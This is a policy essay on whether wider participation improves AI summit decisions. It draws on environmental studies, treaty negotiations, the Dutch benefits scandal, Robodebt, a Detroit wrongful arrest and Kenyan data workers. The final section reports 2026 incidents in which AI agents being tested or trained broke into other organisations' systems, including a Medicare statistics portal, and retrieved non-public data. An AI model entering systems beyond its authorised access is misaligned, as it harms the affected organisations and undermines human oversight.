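There is a simple statistical argument for a varied guest list. Suppose a host asks *n* experts to estimate something, such as the chance that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, and takes the average. Assume that each estimate is unbiased, that all have the same variance σ², and that the average correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*. The variance of the average is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. With *m* fully independent experts it would be σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

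*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| People consulted | Average correlation of their errors | Independent opinions they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 10.3 |

The correlations behind these figures are invented, and the real ones for summit guests are unknown. But the figures show how quickly extra experts stop helping. As a group grows, the number of independent experts it is worth approaches 1 / *r*, so with a correlation of 0.3, a group of any size is worth no more than about 3.3 independent experts. Experts' errors may well be correlated, because many of them trained in the same departments, read the same papers and depend on the same few companies for information about the latest models.

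Supporters of this argument tend to skip its limits. People from outside the field may individually make larger errors. In the example above, the 20 varied people do worse than the 100 similar experts if the variance of their individual errors is more than about 3.1 times that of the experts. The argument also assumes that nobody is biased. If everyone leans the same way, adding people only makes the group more confident in the wrong answer.

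How the host combines the opinions also matters. Suppose the 20 people join the 100 experts, individual errors are the same size in both groups, and the two groups' errors are unrelated. With the best weighting, the combined answer is as accurate as the average of about 13.5 independent opinions. If the host simply averages all 120 answers, that falls to about 4.6, because the experts' shared errors dominate. A few outsiders in a large room may add much less than they could if the host gives every answer equal weight.

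Choosing an agenda is only partly a problem of estimation, however. How fast models are improving has a right answer, and averaging estimates can bring a host closer to it. But whether ministers should spend two days on loss of control or on wrongly refused benefits also depends on how much weight they give to a small chance of catastrophe and to a harm that is already happening. In the UN submissions, governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first. A midpoint between those priorities would not be more accurate than either, because there is no true value for it to approach.

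Setting an agenda also involves noticing problems, so someone who raises one that nobody else had thought of may be worth inviting even if all her estimates are poor.

### Decision quality in environmental cases

Most of the evidence on decision quality comes from environmental policy. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle 2000, a discussion paper later published as a journal article in 2002) draws on 239 published case studies of public involvement in the United States, selected from more than 1,800 that Beierle's team screened. Over 80% of the decisions concerned a single site, such as a polluted factory or a park.

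The researchers read each case study and scored over 100 features, usually as low, medium or high. They judged outcomes by eight criteria, including whether the decision was more cost-effective than a likely alternative, whether some participants gained without anyone losing, and whether participants added information or new ideas. They could rate the outcome in 172 cases, of which 117 scored high, 24 medium and 31 low.

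The results differed by type of process. The last column of the table shows how often participants had good technical resources, meaning their own training together with access to information and outside experts.

| Form of participation | Cases with a high-quality outcome | Share with good technical resources |
|---|---|---|
| Public meetings and hearings | 16 of 30 (53%) | 39% |
| Advisory committees that did not seek consensus | 26 of 41 (63%) | 66% |
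| Advisory committees that sought consensus | 37 of 54 (69%) | 85% |
| Negotiation or mediation | 38 of 47 (81%) | 92% |

Two of the cases may help explain these numbers. At the Lipari landfill in New Jersey, the Environmental Protection Agency relied on public meetings whose agenda it tightly controlled. Residents had little technical help and contributed little to the decision. At Fernald, a former nuclear weapons plant in Ohio, a citizens' committee spent two years on the clean-up with help from outside consultants. The Department of Energy credited the committee's plan with saving taxpayers more than $2 billion.

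Beierle also found only a weak correlation (0.22) between good technical resources and good outcomes. One reason was that some well-informed participants had no real way to influence the decision. Of the five levels of access, they had only attendance and perhaps the chance to speak.

These results are encouraging, but the method favored participation. The researchers had no comparison group of similar decisions that officials had made alone. They assumed that some public input was better than none, and they scored 72 of the 172 outcomes on a single criterion. They often relied on what participants or authors believed would otherwise have happened. Processes that sought consensus also tended to last longer and have more money, so seeking consensus may explain only part of their success.

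Researchers may also write mainly about successes. Beierle tested for this by comparing cases that researchers had chosen to illustrate success or failure, or had been closely involved in, with the rest. Of the cases in the first group, 73% had high-quality outcomes, compared with 68% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This gives some reassurance that researchers didn't exaggerate success, but the test can't detect failed processes that nobody wrote up.

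In about 40% of the cases with data, most of the public participants had significant technical skills or experience of the issue, and they had little in only about 15%. The findings are therefore better evidence for including knowledgeable people with a stake in the decision than for including a cross section of citizens.

In *Pathways to Implementation*, Jager, Newig and colleagues (2019) analysed a newer database of just over 300 published cases using structural equation modelling, a statistical method for testing a chain of possible causes. Participation was generally associated with stricter environmental standards in the resulting decisions, especially where people communicated intensively and had some power to decide. Part of the effect seemed to come from participants' views moving closer together, and part from the skills they gained.

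Across these cases, participants' power to shape the decision was the most consistent predictor of a strong environmental result, even after accounting for what the agency in charge wanted. Intensive communication was associated with better conservation, but not with better protection of people's health. Participants' attitudes to the environment also mattered a good deal.

The last of these findings suggests some caution, because if participants who care about the environment produce stricter rules, participants with other priorities might weaken them. A stricter environmental standard is also only one measure of a good decision. For AI, people don't even agree on what counts as an improvement, since a labour union, a start-up and a laboratory that tests for biological risks would each judge the same declaration differently.

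### The public and the participants see legitimacy differently

In *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (2013), Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer asked whether ordinary people care who takes part in climate negotiations. They used survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions and compare their answers. They report that people favoured involving environmental groups and scientific institutions, but not business.

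People responded more strongly to changes in civil society involvement than to fixed arrangements. Support fell when negotiators excluded civil society and rose when they added it. In a summary for policymakers in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, Gampfer (2013) suggests that governments could use this effect to raise support for climate policy where it is low.

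If the same is true of AI, withdrawing public access may do more damage than never having offered it. After New Delhi let the public in, a later host that went back to a list of 120 organisations could attract more criticism than Bletchley did with a similar list. But the survey respondents were reacting to a description a researcher gave them. Most people will never learn who attended an AI summit, so the effect outside a survey is probably much smaller.

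Organisations that take part in international bodies seem harder to convince that participation makes those bodies more democratic. Agné, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2015), in *Does stakeholder involvement foster democratic legitimacy in international organizations?*, surveyed organisations whose involvement ranged from slight to extensive. Supporters of "stakeholder democracy" would expect the more involved ones to regard these bodies as more democratic, but the researchers found no such benefit and concluded that the mechanism "does not work". *The stakeholder model paradox* (2018) treats this as a puzzle that recent research has left unexplained.

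The two findings are compatible because they concern different people. Members of the public who hear that civil society was present may assume it had influence, while a campaigner who was in the room knows whether anyone changed the draft. People who are closely involved with a body may also learn about its faults, or the most dissatisfied organisations may push hardest for access. A survey at one point in time can't easily separate these explanations.

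Hosts could gain public approval by inviting groups to speak and still disappoint the groups themselves, much as Arnstein warned in 1969. A host therefore can't settle whether a summit was legitimate by asking only the public or only the invited groups.

More recent work is often more optimistic, though it tends to rest on weaker tests. The OECD's *Towards meaningful civil society participation at the international level* draws on a comparison of existing arrangements and interviews with officials and civil society organisations. Democracy Without Borders describes it as covering more than 25 mechanisms and relays its claim that participation can improve legitimacy, trust and the quality of decisions. Such interviews can help explain why an arrangement frustrates people or how to run it better. They are much less useful for finding out what would have happened without it, particularly if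 many interviewees run the arrangement or hope to keep their access.

### What happens after a decision

The evidence is mixed on whether having participants help write an agreement improves its implementation by winning their support. Beierle reviewed earlier studies of environmental mediation, which found a gap between what the parties had agreed and what happened. He also reviewed American cases in which agencies negotiated rules with the people they regulated, and disputes often reopened those agreements later. His own work on planning around the Great Lakes found no consistent link between good participation and implementation.

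*Can participation improve environmental governance?* (Newig, Kochskämper and colleagues, 2017) compared three cases of water planning, with more hopeful results. The process that had real two-way discussion, good facilitation and promises of voluntary action from participants produced the best plans and the best implementation. Three cases can't establish a general rule, but it makes sense that the promises would help, because a farmer who has promised to change how he uses fertiliser can start without waiting for the ministry.

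Countries have been more likely to ratify environmental agreements that gave outside organisations more access to later meetings of the parties. This holds in data on 154 countries and 178 agreements between 1950 and 2011, after controlling for other features of the treaties and countries. Ratification is a step towards implementation, but a government can ratify an agreement and then do very little. The organisations also did not necessarily have access to the drafting of the agreements.

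### How many organisations, and what they may do

Decision-making in international organisations is a closer comparison to AI summits than a decision about a landfill site. In *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations*, Vikberg counted how many outside organisations attended the meetings of 15 decision-making bodies between 1975 and 2017, and how many policies each body adopted. The bodies belonged to eight international organisations, including the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Trade Organization (WTO).

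He usually studied two bodies in the same organisation, such as the WHO's assembly and its executive board. A new disease would create work for both. If participation and output rise in only one, that is better evidence that participation affects output than a comparison with, say, the International Labour Organization, which faces different problems.

On average, having more organisations take part made no clear difference to policy output, but the result varied with what they were allowed to do. Where they could make statements, as at the conference of the UN's food and agriculture agency, ten more organisations were associated with roughly 4 to 5% more policies at the next year's meetings. Output fell slightly as numbers rose where they could only watch, as at the WTO's ministerial conferences.

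The number of participating organisations also mattered. Output increased as participation grew from a low level, but the gains shrank and eventually disappeared. Vikberg reports only rounded values for the relevant coefficients, so the peak could lie anywhere between about 170 and 590 organisations. A summit with 120 organisations would be below that range and an event with thousands of exhibitors well above it, though he did not study events of that kind.

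His study is a conference paper, and it counts policies without assessing their quality. By that measure, a body that adopts twenty empty resolutions looks more productive than one that adopts a single good treaty. He also found no clear difference between the effects of business groups and civil society groups, but a count can't show whether a policy favoured one group over the other.

### The disability rights convention

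Affected people took a much larger part in two well-known treaty negotiations than they have in any AI summit. One produced the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. In December 2001 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to consider such a treaty, as Mexico had proposed. Disability organisations campaigned under the slogan "Nothing about us without us", and governments gave them an unusual amount of access.

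In January 2004 a working group of 40 wrote the draft of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities that governments then negotiated. The group had 27 members from governments, 12 from non-governmental organisations, mostly those of disabled people, and one from national human rights institutions. Many disability organisations worked together in the International Disability Caucus, which proposed wording for individual articles. The General Assembly set up a voluntary fund to help participants from poorer countries attend. It adopted the convention in December 2006, which was fast for a human rights treaty.

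What the organisations achieved is easier to trace than usual because the working group's draft, many of the organisations' proposals and daily summaries of the talks are public. The clearest example concerns legal capacity, which includes a person's right to make decisions that count in law, such as signing a contract. A footnote in the draft that negotiators approved in August 2006 would have limited the term in the Arabic, Chinese and Russian versions to holding rights, without the power to exercise them. The Caucus campaigned against the footnote, and governments removed it before the Assembly adopted the text. Some governments had also opposed it, so the Caucus was not solely responsible for its removal.

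The organisations did not get everything they wanted, and they disagreed with each other. Groups of people who had experienced psychiatric treatment sought an explicit ban on forced treatment, but the convention contains only a general sentence on respect for physical and mental integrity. Organisations of deaf and blind people wanted to protect specialised education, while others wanted every child in a mainstream school. A host who invited one group to speak for all disabled people would have had to choose between these positions.

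Their involvement also did not guarantee implementation. Almost every country has joined the convention, but some joined with reservations about how they would apply it. For example, Australia and Canada stated on joining that they would still allow someone else to make decisions for a disabled person in some circumstances. Those statements concern the article on legal capacity that the Caucus had fought hard for.

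### The landmine ban

In 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Its campaigners included survivors such as Tun Channareth, who had lost both legs to a mine near the Cambodian border. Governments could change an existing weapons convention only by consensus, and in 1996 they agreed on new restrictions but no ban. Canada responded by inviting any government that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997.

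Those governments negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997. A two-thirds majority could adopt it, so one country could not block it. The Campaign had official observer status, which let its members speak in the negotiations but not vote. In December, 122 governments signed the treaty.

The table shows the provisions that participants in the two negotiations most often claim to have influenced.

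| Treaty | Provision | Claimed influence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability, Article 4 | Governments must consult disabled people's organisations on laws and policies that concern them | The organisations turned their slogan into a legal duty | Fairly strong: the duty is in the working group's draft, which they helped to write |
| Disability, Article 12 | Disabled people have equal legal capacity, with support to exercise it | The Caucus got the limiting footnote removed | Strong on the change itself, weaker on its cause |
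| Disability, Article 33 | Disabled people's organisations take part in national monitoring | The Caucus secured them a role | Moderate: it made proposals, but some governments also wanted this |
| Landmines, Article 2 | The ban covers mines designed for a person to set off | The Campaign got the word "primarily" removed before "designed" | Fairly strong: the Campaign asked for this, and the 1996 definition had the word |
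| Landmines, Article 6 | Governments able to do so must help care for survivors and reintegrate them | Survivors got assistance into a disarmament treaty | Moderate: much of it comes from participants' own accounts |

The word "primarily" in the draft could have let a government keep a mine by claiming it had another main purpose, even if a child could set it off by stepping on it. People who had spent years clearing mines or treating the injured were well placed to notice this, which is why access to a draft can matter so much.

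Neither case proves that participation caused the treaty. Mexico and Canada had their own reasons to lead, and both treaties might have existed in some form without the campaigners. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and five European countries that border Russia gave notice in 2025 that they would leave. A group of willing governments can produce a stronger text, but the countries with the most at stake may not join or may leave.

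Since the signing, the Campaign has also tracked what individual governments have done, publishing regular reports called *Landmine Monitor* since 1999. The outside groups that grade AI companies' safety frameworks do something similar, but they have no treaty to compare a company's conduct against.

### Delay, dilution and capture

Vikberg cites research on the European Union in which consulting outside groups slowed decisions, particularly when many of them responded. Other work he cites suggests that participation may also slow international organisations' reactions to a crisis. Such delays are a serious problem for AI policy, where a model can be obsolete within a year. They matter less if participants help choose the agenda months before a meeting than if they must approve an emergency response to a cyberattack.

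The treaty cases suggest that the right to block a text does more harm than the number of people who comment on it, although some people also expect wider participation to weaken texts because each new participant can ask for another exception. Governments negotiating by consensus failed to agree on a landmine ban in 1996. A year later, negotiations under a majority rule produced one, with campaigners in the room. The New Delhi declaration is vague even though governments agreed on it without civil society drafting it.

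This seems to conflict with Beierle's finding that processes seeking consensus did better. But the neighbours of a polluted site usually have to live with some solution, so they have a reason to keep looking for one. A government at a summit can be content with no rule, and when decisions require consensus, it can block one by withholding its agreement.

Well-funded participants can also dominate an open process, since they can afford to send someone to every meeting. In the negotiations Beierle studied, the participants were typically professional representatives of organised groups. They can be very good at the job, but an organisation needs money to employ them.

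Finally, both treaties are famous because they succeeded. The 2009 UN climate summit in Copenhagen is a counterexample. More than 40,000 people applied to attend, the venue held about 15,000, and the organisers restricted civil society's access in the final days. The conference ended with a political accord that governments took note of but did not adopt. Disputes between governments were the main reason for this outcome, but the presence of thousands of campaigners did not prevent it.

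### How far the evidence carries over to AI

There is very little research of this kind on AI policy. Studies of the summits, such as those by Hickok and colleagues and by Alanoca and Okolo, describe who got in and what they could do there, but don't test whether better access led to better decisions. That would be hard to test because there have been only four summits so far, each with a different host and question.

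A summit host could run a small test of whether wider participation improves decisions. Two working groups would receive the same question and technical briefings. One would consist of the usual experts and officials, while the other would include some people who have experienced the AI systems concerned. Reviewers would then grade both proposals without knowing which group wrote which. A single comparison would prove little, but several summits could repeat the test. The organisers would have to agree on the grading criteria beforehand, which would raise the question of whose priorities count.

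The environmental findings are the best substitute for now, though some probably carry over better than others. Knowledge from people who live with a problem should be as useful for a benefits system as for a contaminated river. Participants at any kind of meeting also seem likely to contribute more if they can speak, get technical help and see their suggestions change something. The studies of local decisions and of international organisations both support this, despite using very different methods.

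The size of the benefit is much less likely to carry over to AI summits. Most of Beierle's cases involved one place, one responsible agency and people the organisers could identify. The Cambridge review board had similar advantages. An AI summit lasts a few days, covers many questions and ends in a non-binding text. The people it affects live all over the world, and many don't know that an automated system has made a decision about them.

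The treaties are closer in scale, but they too had an advantage that AI summits lack, because disabled people and landmine survivors had organisations that could choose representatives and keep working on one text for years. People whom a benefits algorithm has wrongly accused of fraud may have nothing else in common, so someone would have to help them find one another before a summit could offer them 12 seats out of 40.

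## What people harmed by automated systems taught policymakers

In December 2013 and June 2014, Lodewijk Asscher, the Dutch minister for social affairs, received letters from and on behalf of parents who had to repay large sums of childcare benefit. The government did not change the practice behind those demands until December 2019. The parents had no established organisation to speak for them, and ministers saw their cases one at a time.

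### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office has paid working parents an allowance for childcare since 2005. In the early years it often checked claims long after paying them and reclaimed the money if it found something wrong. In 2013 the press revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim other benefits, and ministers wanted a much harder line on fraud. The Dutch House of Representatives reported on the consequences in *Unprecedented injustice* (2020).

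The tax office picked out suspect applications with a risk-classification model, a program that learned from earlier correct and incorrect claims. One of its several dozen indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the data protection authority later found the use of this indicator discriminatory. Separately, the office stopped payments to whole groups of parents when it suspected their childcare provider of fraud.

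The model only selected people for a manual check. The worst damage came if an official then found a mistake. Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered €9,000, and the parent paid only €800 of the remaining €1,000. The tax office would demand the whole €9,000 back, although the parent had already spent it on childcare. A missing signature could have the same result. Parents with the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest demands.

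Most people in debt to the office could ask for a repayment plan based on what they could afford. But if officials thought the debt was due to malice or gross negligence, the parent had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, or €375 a month in this example. Those who couldn't pay risked losing their car or their home. Between 2012 and 2019, the office labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent.

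No law explicitly required the office to reclaim the full amount. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised the office to judge each case on its merits, and described the strict reading of the law as merely "arguable". The office chose the strict reading anyway. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this until October 2019.

### Why ministers did not hear the parents

Parents could see that the demands were far out of proportion to their mistakes. Asscher's officials had also reported in August 2013 that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents misled by their childcare provider. But he didn't know how many people were affected, and neither he nor the junior ministers in charge of the tax office asked enough questions to find out. They mostly heard about individual cases, usually presented as fraud, while their regular progress reports contained targets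 and totals.

Responsibility was also split. Asscher's ministry made the policy and the finance ministry, through the tax office, carried it out, so each could refer complaints to the other. The tax office also had a financial reason to keep going, because it had received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by cutting incorrect payments.

At least one insider saw the problem clearly. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the tax office, advised its benefits managers to compensate the parents in one group of cases. They didn't follow her advice, and no one passed it on to the responsible minister.

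The parents got a hearing because people outside the ministries kept asking questions. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, used internal documents to expose what had happened, according to *The exhibition texts in English* from the Belasting & Douane Museum, the tax office's own museum. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman recommended compensation for a few hundred families, but ministers treated the families' case as an isolated one. Journalists and members of parliament kept pressing for answers, and in June 2019 the junior finance minister, Menno Snel, realised that officials had wrongly treated these parents as potential fraudsters.

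A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers, senior officials and other insiders under oath in November 2020. It also received many letters from the public, but its task was to find out what the people at the top had known. The use of nationality in risk profiles was outside its remit, partly because the data protection authority had investigated it. The committee called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned in January 2021 (DutchNews.nl, 2023).

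Parents had a more prominent role in a second, broader inquiry. Its first witnesses, in September 2023, were Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, whose children the authorities had placed in foster care. The couple were still fighting to get them back when the committee reported in February 2024, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). The committee looked beyond childcare benefit and found that digital services and budget cuts had left people with less help filling in forms, just as stricter laws made innocent mistakes more expensive, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

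At the 2020 hearings, the committee asked its witnesses what they had learned. Wopke Hoekstra, the finance minister, said "if only we had entered into a dialogue with parents" earlier, because it would have made a much deeper impression on him. Mark Rutte, the Prime Minister, concluded that the government should never make an agency cover missed anti-fraud targets from its own budget. Rutte's lesson is probably more useful, because a minister who is moved by talking to parents can still leave an agency with a financial reason to ignore them.

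### What the Dutch state has and hasn't repaired

Since December 2019, the tax office has based repayments on the childcare costs that parents actually paid. The government also plans to abolish the allowance and pay childcare providers directly from 2029, if parliament agrees, as IamExpat's *Childcare in the Netherlands set to become more affordable in 2027* reports. Parents would then no longer risk having to repay the allowance. Officials had spent years preparing a similar system before ministers dropped it in 2018.

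Compensation has been much slower. About 69,000 people applied, and the government recognised more than 43,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, according to the Dutch government's online statement *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). By February 2026, all the recognised victims had received their main assessment, but about 7,400 were contesting it.

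Many parents had also lost things that the standard payment doesn't cover, such as a house or a job. By March, around 19,000 had applied for compensation for these additional losses and 3,300 had received it, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). One committee would have needed another 15 years to reach all of the roughly 9,000 parents in its queue, so the government asked them to choose a quicker route with standardised amounts.

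Roughly 80% of parents chose a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, whose staff interview each of them, according to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*. The wait there has grown to 180 days, compared with 45 for the government's online route. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the foundation was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to reach 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. Sandra Palmen, who gave the unheeded advice in 2017, is the minister pressing it to speed up. Parents evidently want someone to listen to them, but doing that carefully adds to a wait that has already lasted years.

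The courts disagree about whether to fine the benefits office for late decisions on parents' actual losses. In June 2026 the Council of State found that these decisions were completely stuck, and it stopped imposing fines because they no longer made the office faster. A lower court has continued to impose them, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie*. The lower court argued that parents would otherwise have no way to enforce a ruling, and noted that the Council had stressed the value of dissent after the scandal.

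Prevention is also incomplete. A state commission designed a test for public bodies to check themselves for discrimination. The national coordinator against racism wanted to make it compulsory for state agencies, but the interior minister decided to keep it voluntary.

### Robodebt and the arithmetic of a false debt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments. It used simple automation, not machine learning, and anyone can reproduce its central error with a calculator.

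Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had figures for the whole year. The scheme divided annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, a claimant can earn $100 without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Anna earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other half.

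| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| What Anna earned per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| What the scheme assumed she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit the scheme would have allowed | Not relevant, as she made no claim | $50 |

With an assumed income of $1,000, Anna loses half of $900, or $450, which leaves a benefit of $50. The scheme would therefore calculate that the government had overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

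Averaging doesn't produce a false debt for someone who claims all year and always earns enough to lose part of the benefit but not all of it, because the errors cancel out. They don't cancel out for people who move between work and benefits, as many people who need benefits do. If Ben earned $1,000 every fortnight, claimed for half the year and hid his income, he really would owe $5,850. His annual tax record would be identical to Anna's, so officials couldn't have used it to work out which of the two had been honest.

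Anna would have known at once that the debt was wrong, but under the scheme she had to prove it, perhaps by finding payslips from a job she had left years earlier.

The scheme began as a pilot in April 2015, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). One of them was Felicity de Somerville, a mother. In 2017, a debt collection agency took $11,500 from her bank account. She told her story in The New Daily's *Robodebt victims urge action on royal commission report* (2023).

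Officials had received warnings too, and the commission heard that some had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Litigation forced the government to act. Legal aid lawyers brought cases for individual claimants, and in November 2019 the Federal Court declared a debt based on averaging unlawful. A class action followed. In 2020 the government agreed to an A$1.2 billion settlement, cancelled all debts that relied on averaging, and apologised through Prime Minister Scott Morrison.

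### What the Royal Commission did with victims' evidence

A new government set up the Robodebt Royal Commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. The commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and received 1,099 submissions, and the government gave it more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. One chapter of the final report describes the effects on victims, partly in their own words, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

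The commission could compare these accounts with the government's emails and briefings. A victim could describe how it felt to receive a demand for money she didn't owe, but she couldn't know that officials had doubted its legality before sending it. Holmes needed the documents and the power to question officials in public to establish that.

The government accepted all 56 of her recommendations, fully or in principle, but acceptance in principle can mean a long wait. In early 2025, the government was still consulting on how to build the consistent legal framework she had recommended for automated government services.

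Holmes judged a compensation scheme for all the victims too complex and suggested raising welfare payments instead, according to SBS. Welfare groups liked the idea of higher payments, but one objected that they were no substitute for compensation. Someone who had left the benefits system by 2023 would have gained nothing from a higher rate. Some victims returned to court with evidence that had emerged at the commission, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million.

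Holding individuals responsible has taken longer. The commission sent the names of six people to the national anti-corruption body, which at first declined to investigate. It reversed that decision in February 2025 after its inspector criticised how it was made.

Robodebt still has lessons for people who govern more advanced AI, because the most damaging choices were not technical. The government acted on an unreliable inference, left the poorest people to disprove it, and kept going even when they did. It could make the same choices with a machine-learning model, and someone like Anna might not be able to find the error with a calculator.

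### Robert Williams and the Detroit police

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The police ran a blurry image from the security video through facial recognition software, which wrongly flagged the driving licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man. WFIN's *Man gets $300K settlement after wrongful accusation; cops change facial recognition technology* describes how they arrested him on his front lawn in January 2020 as his wife and two young daughters watched. They held him for about 30 hours.

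Williams could see that he was not the man in the picture. After the facial recognition match, the detective put Williams's photo in a line-up, and a witness picked it out. This looked like further evidence, but the witness hadn't been in the shop and had only seen the same video. Facial recognition software searches for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness is quite likely to choose the person it finds, even if he is innocent. The line-up therefore added almost nothing to the match. A judge then signed the arrest warrant after the detective left out important facts, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that represented Williams.

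Residents had warned the city about the technology less than a year before Williams's arrest, Metro Times reported. But they could point only to a general risk, and the police could answer that they used the software carefully. Williams provided a documented case. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that he first asked for an apology and a change of policy. He sued in April 2021.

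By then the police had written their own rules. A match needed three sign-offs and could serve only as a tip, according to a police statement in FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*. In 2023 they still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she hadn't committed. The rules had allowed officers to confirm a match with a line-up and arrest the person the witness chose.

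Under the settlement of June 2024, the city paid Williams $300,000 and the police accepted stricter rules, which MIRS News' *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* summarises:

- Officers may not arrest anyone on the basis of a match alone.
- They may not hold a line-up on that basis either, unless they have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
- They must receive training on the risks of the technology.
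- The department must audit past cases in which it used facial recognition.

The rule on line-ups directly addresses what went wrong for Williams and Woodruff, which a general promise to use the technology responsibly would not have done. The ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) also required the city to enforce the new police directive, though the city admitted no liability.

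On the five levels of access, the lawsuit moved Williams from having no say to deciding, because there could be no settlement without his agreement. Few people in his position get that far. He needed help from a civil liberties organisation and a university law clinic, and the case took more than three years. He still didn't get everything he wanted, as he would prefer the police not to use facial recognition at all, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The settlement covers one city, and a court can enforce it for only four years, so from mid-2028 the police will largely decide whether to keep the rules.

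### Data workers in Kenya

AI also affects the people who help make it. Companies pay workers to label the text and images that models learn from, and to remove violent or abusive material from social media. Much of this work takes place in Kenya through outsourcing firms.

In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Nairobi had read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture to help train a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. The workers, employed by Sama under a contract with OpenAI, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said it offered them counselling, but workers told the magazine that the counselling was inadequate.

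Officials might not have heard about this for several reasons. The workers had signed confidentiality agreements, and the company whose product they were improving did not employ them. Kenya's government also wanted the jobs. In December 2024, President William Ruto publicly sided with the outsourcing firms and promised them protection from lawsuits.

The lawsuits began with Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi and lost his job after trying to organise his colleagues. He sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner, in 2022. The following year, more than 180 other moderators sued over their dismissal. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company that didn't employ the workers, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed the cases to go ahead. The ruling was important for anyone who works for an AI company through a contractor, but it settled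 only where the moderators could sue. In 2025 they were still waiting for a decision on their claims.

The workers have also organised. In May 2023 more than 150 of them voted in Nairobi to form a union for African content moderators. That summer, some former ChatGPT labellers petitioned the Kenyan parliament to investigate their working conditions. Others founded the Data Labelers Association, which started recruiting members in early 2025. They want better pay, secure contracts and proper mental health care.

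There is little sign that these demands have reached a summit. Kenya's government was on the guest list for Bletchley, but no trade union was, and none of the declarations contains a promise about data workers' pay or conditions. Later hosts addressed work, but the usage data that companies promised in New Delhi is more likely to help an office worker whose tasks a chatbot takes over than the person in Nairobi who labelled the chatbot's training data.

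### The AI agents of 2026

In all four cases, the people affected knew something was wrong before the officials did. This changed in 2026, when AI agents being tested or trained began to enter other organisations' computer systems.

Hugging Face discovered the July attack on its systems and disclosed it before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, didn't notice when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into one of the agency's statistics portals in June and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

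Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from official emails and text messages how the news reached the government:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the agency provides for security tips from the public |
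| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

Australia had the kind of institute that governments had promoted since Bletchley, but it heard about the breach three months late, and nobody had a clear duty to tell it sooner.

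The delay was a main subject when a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter, so they contacted technical staff rather than ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. By the time of the hearing, the company had changed its practice and had told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours.

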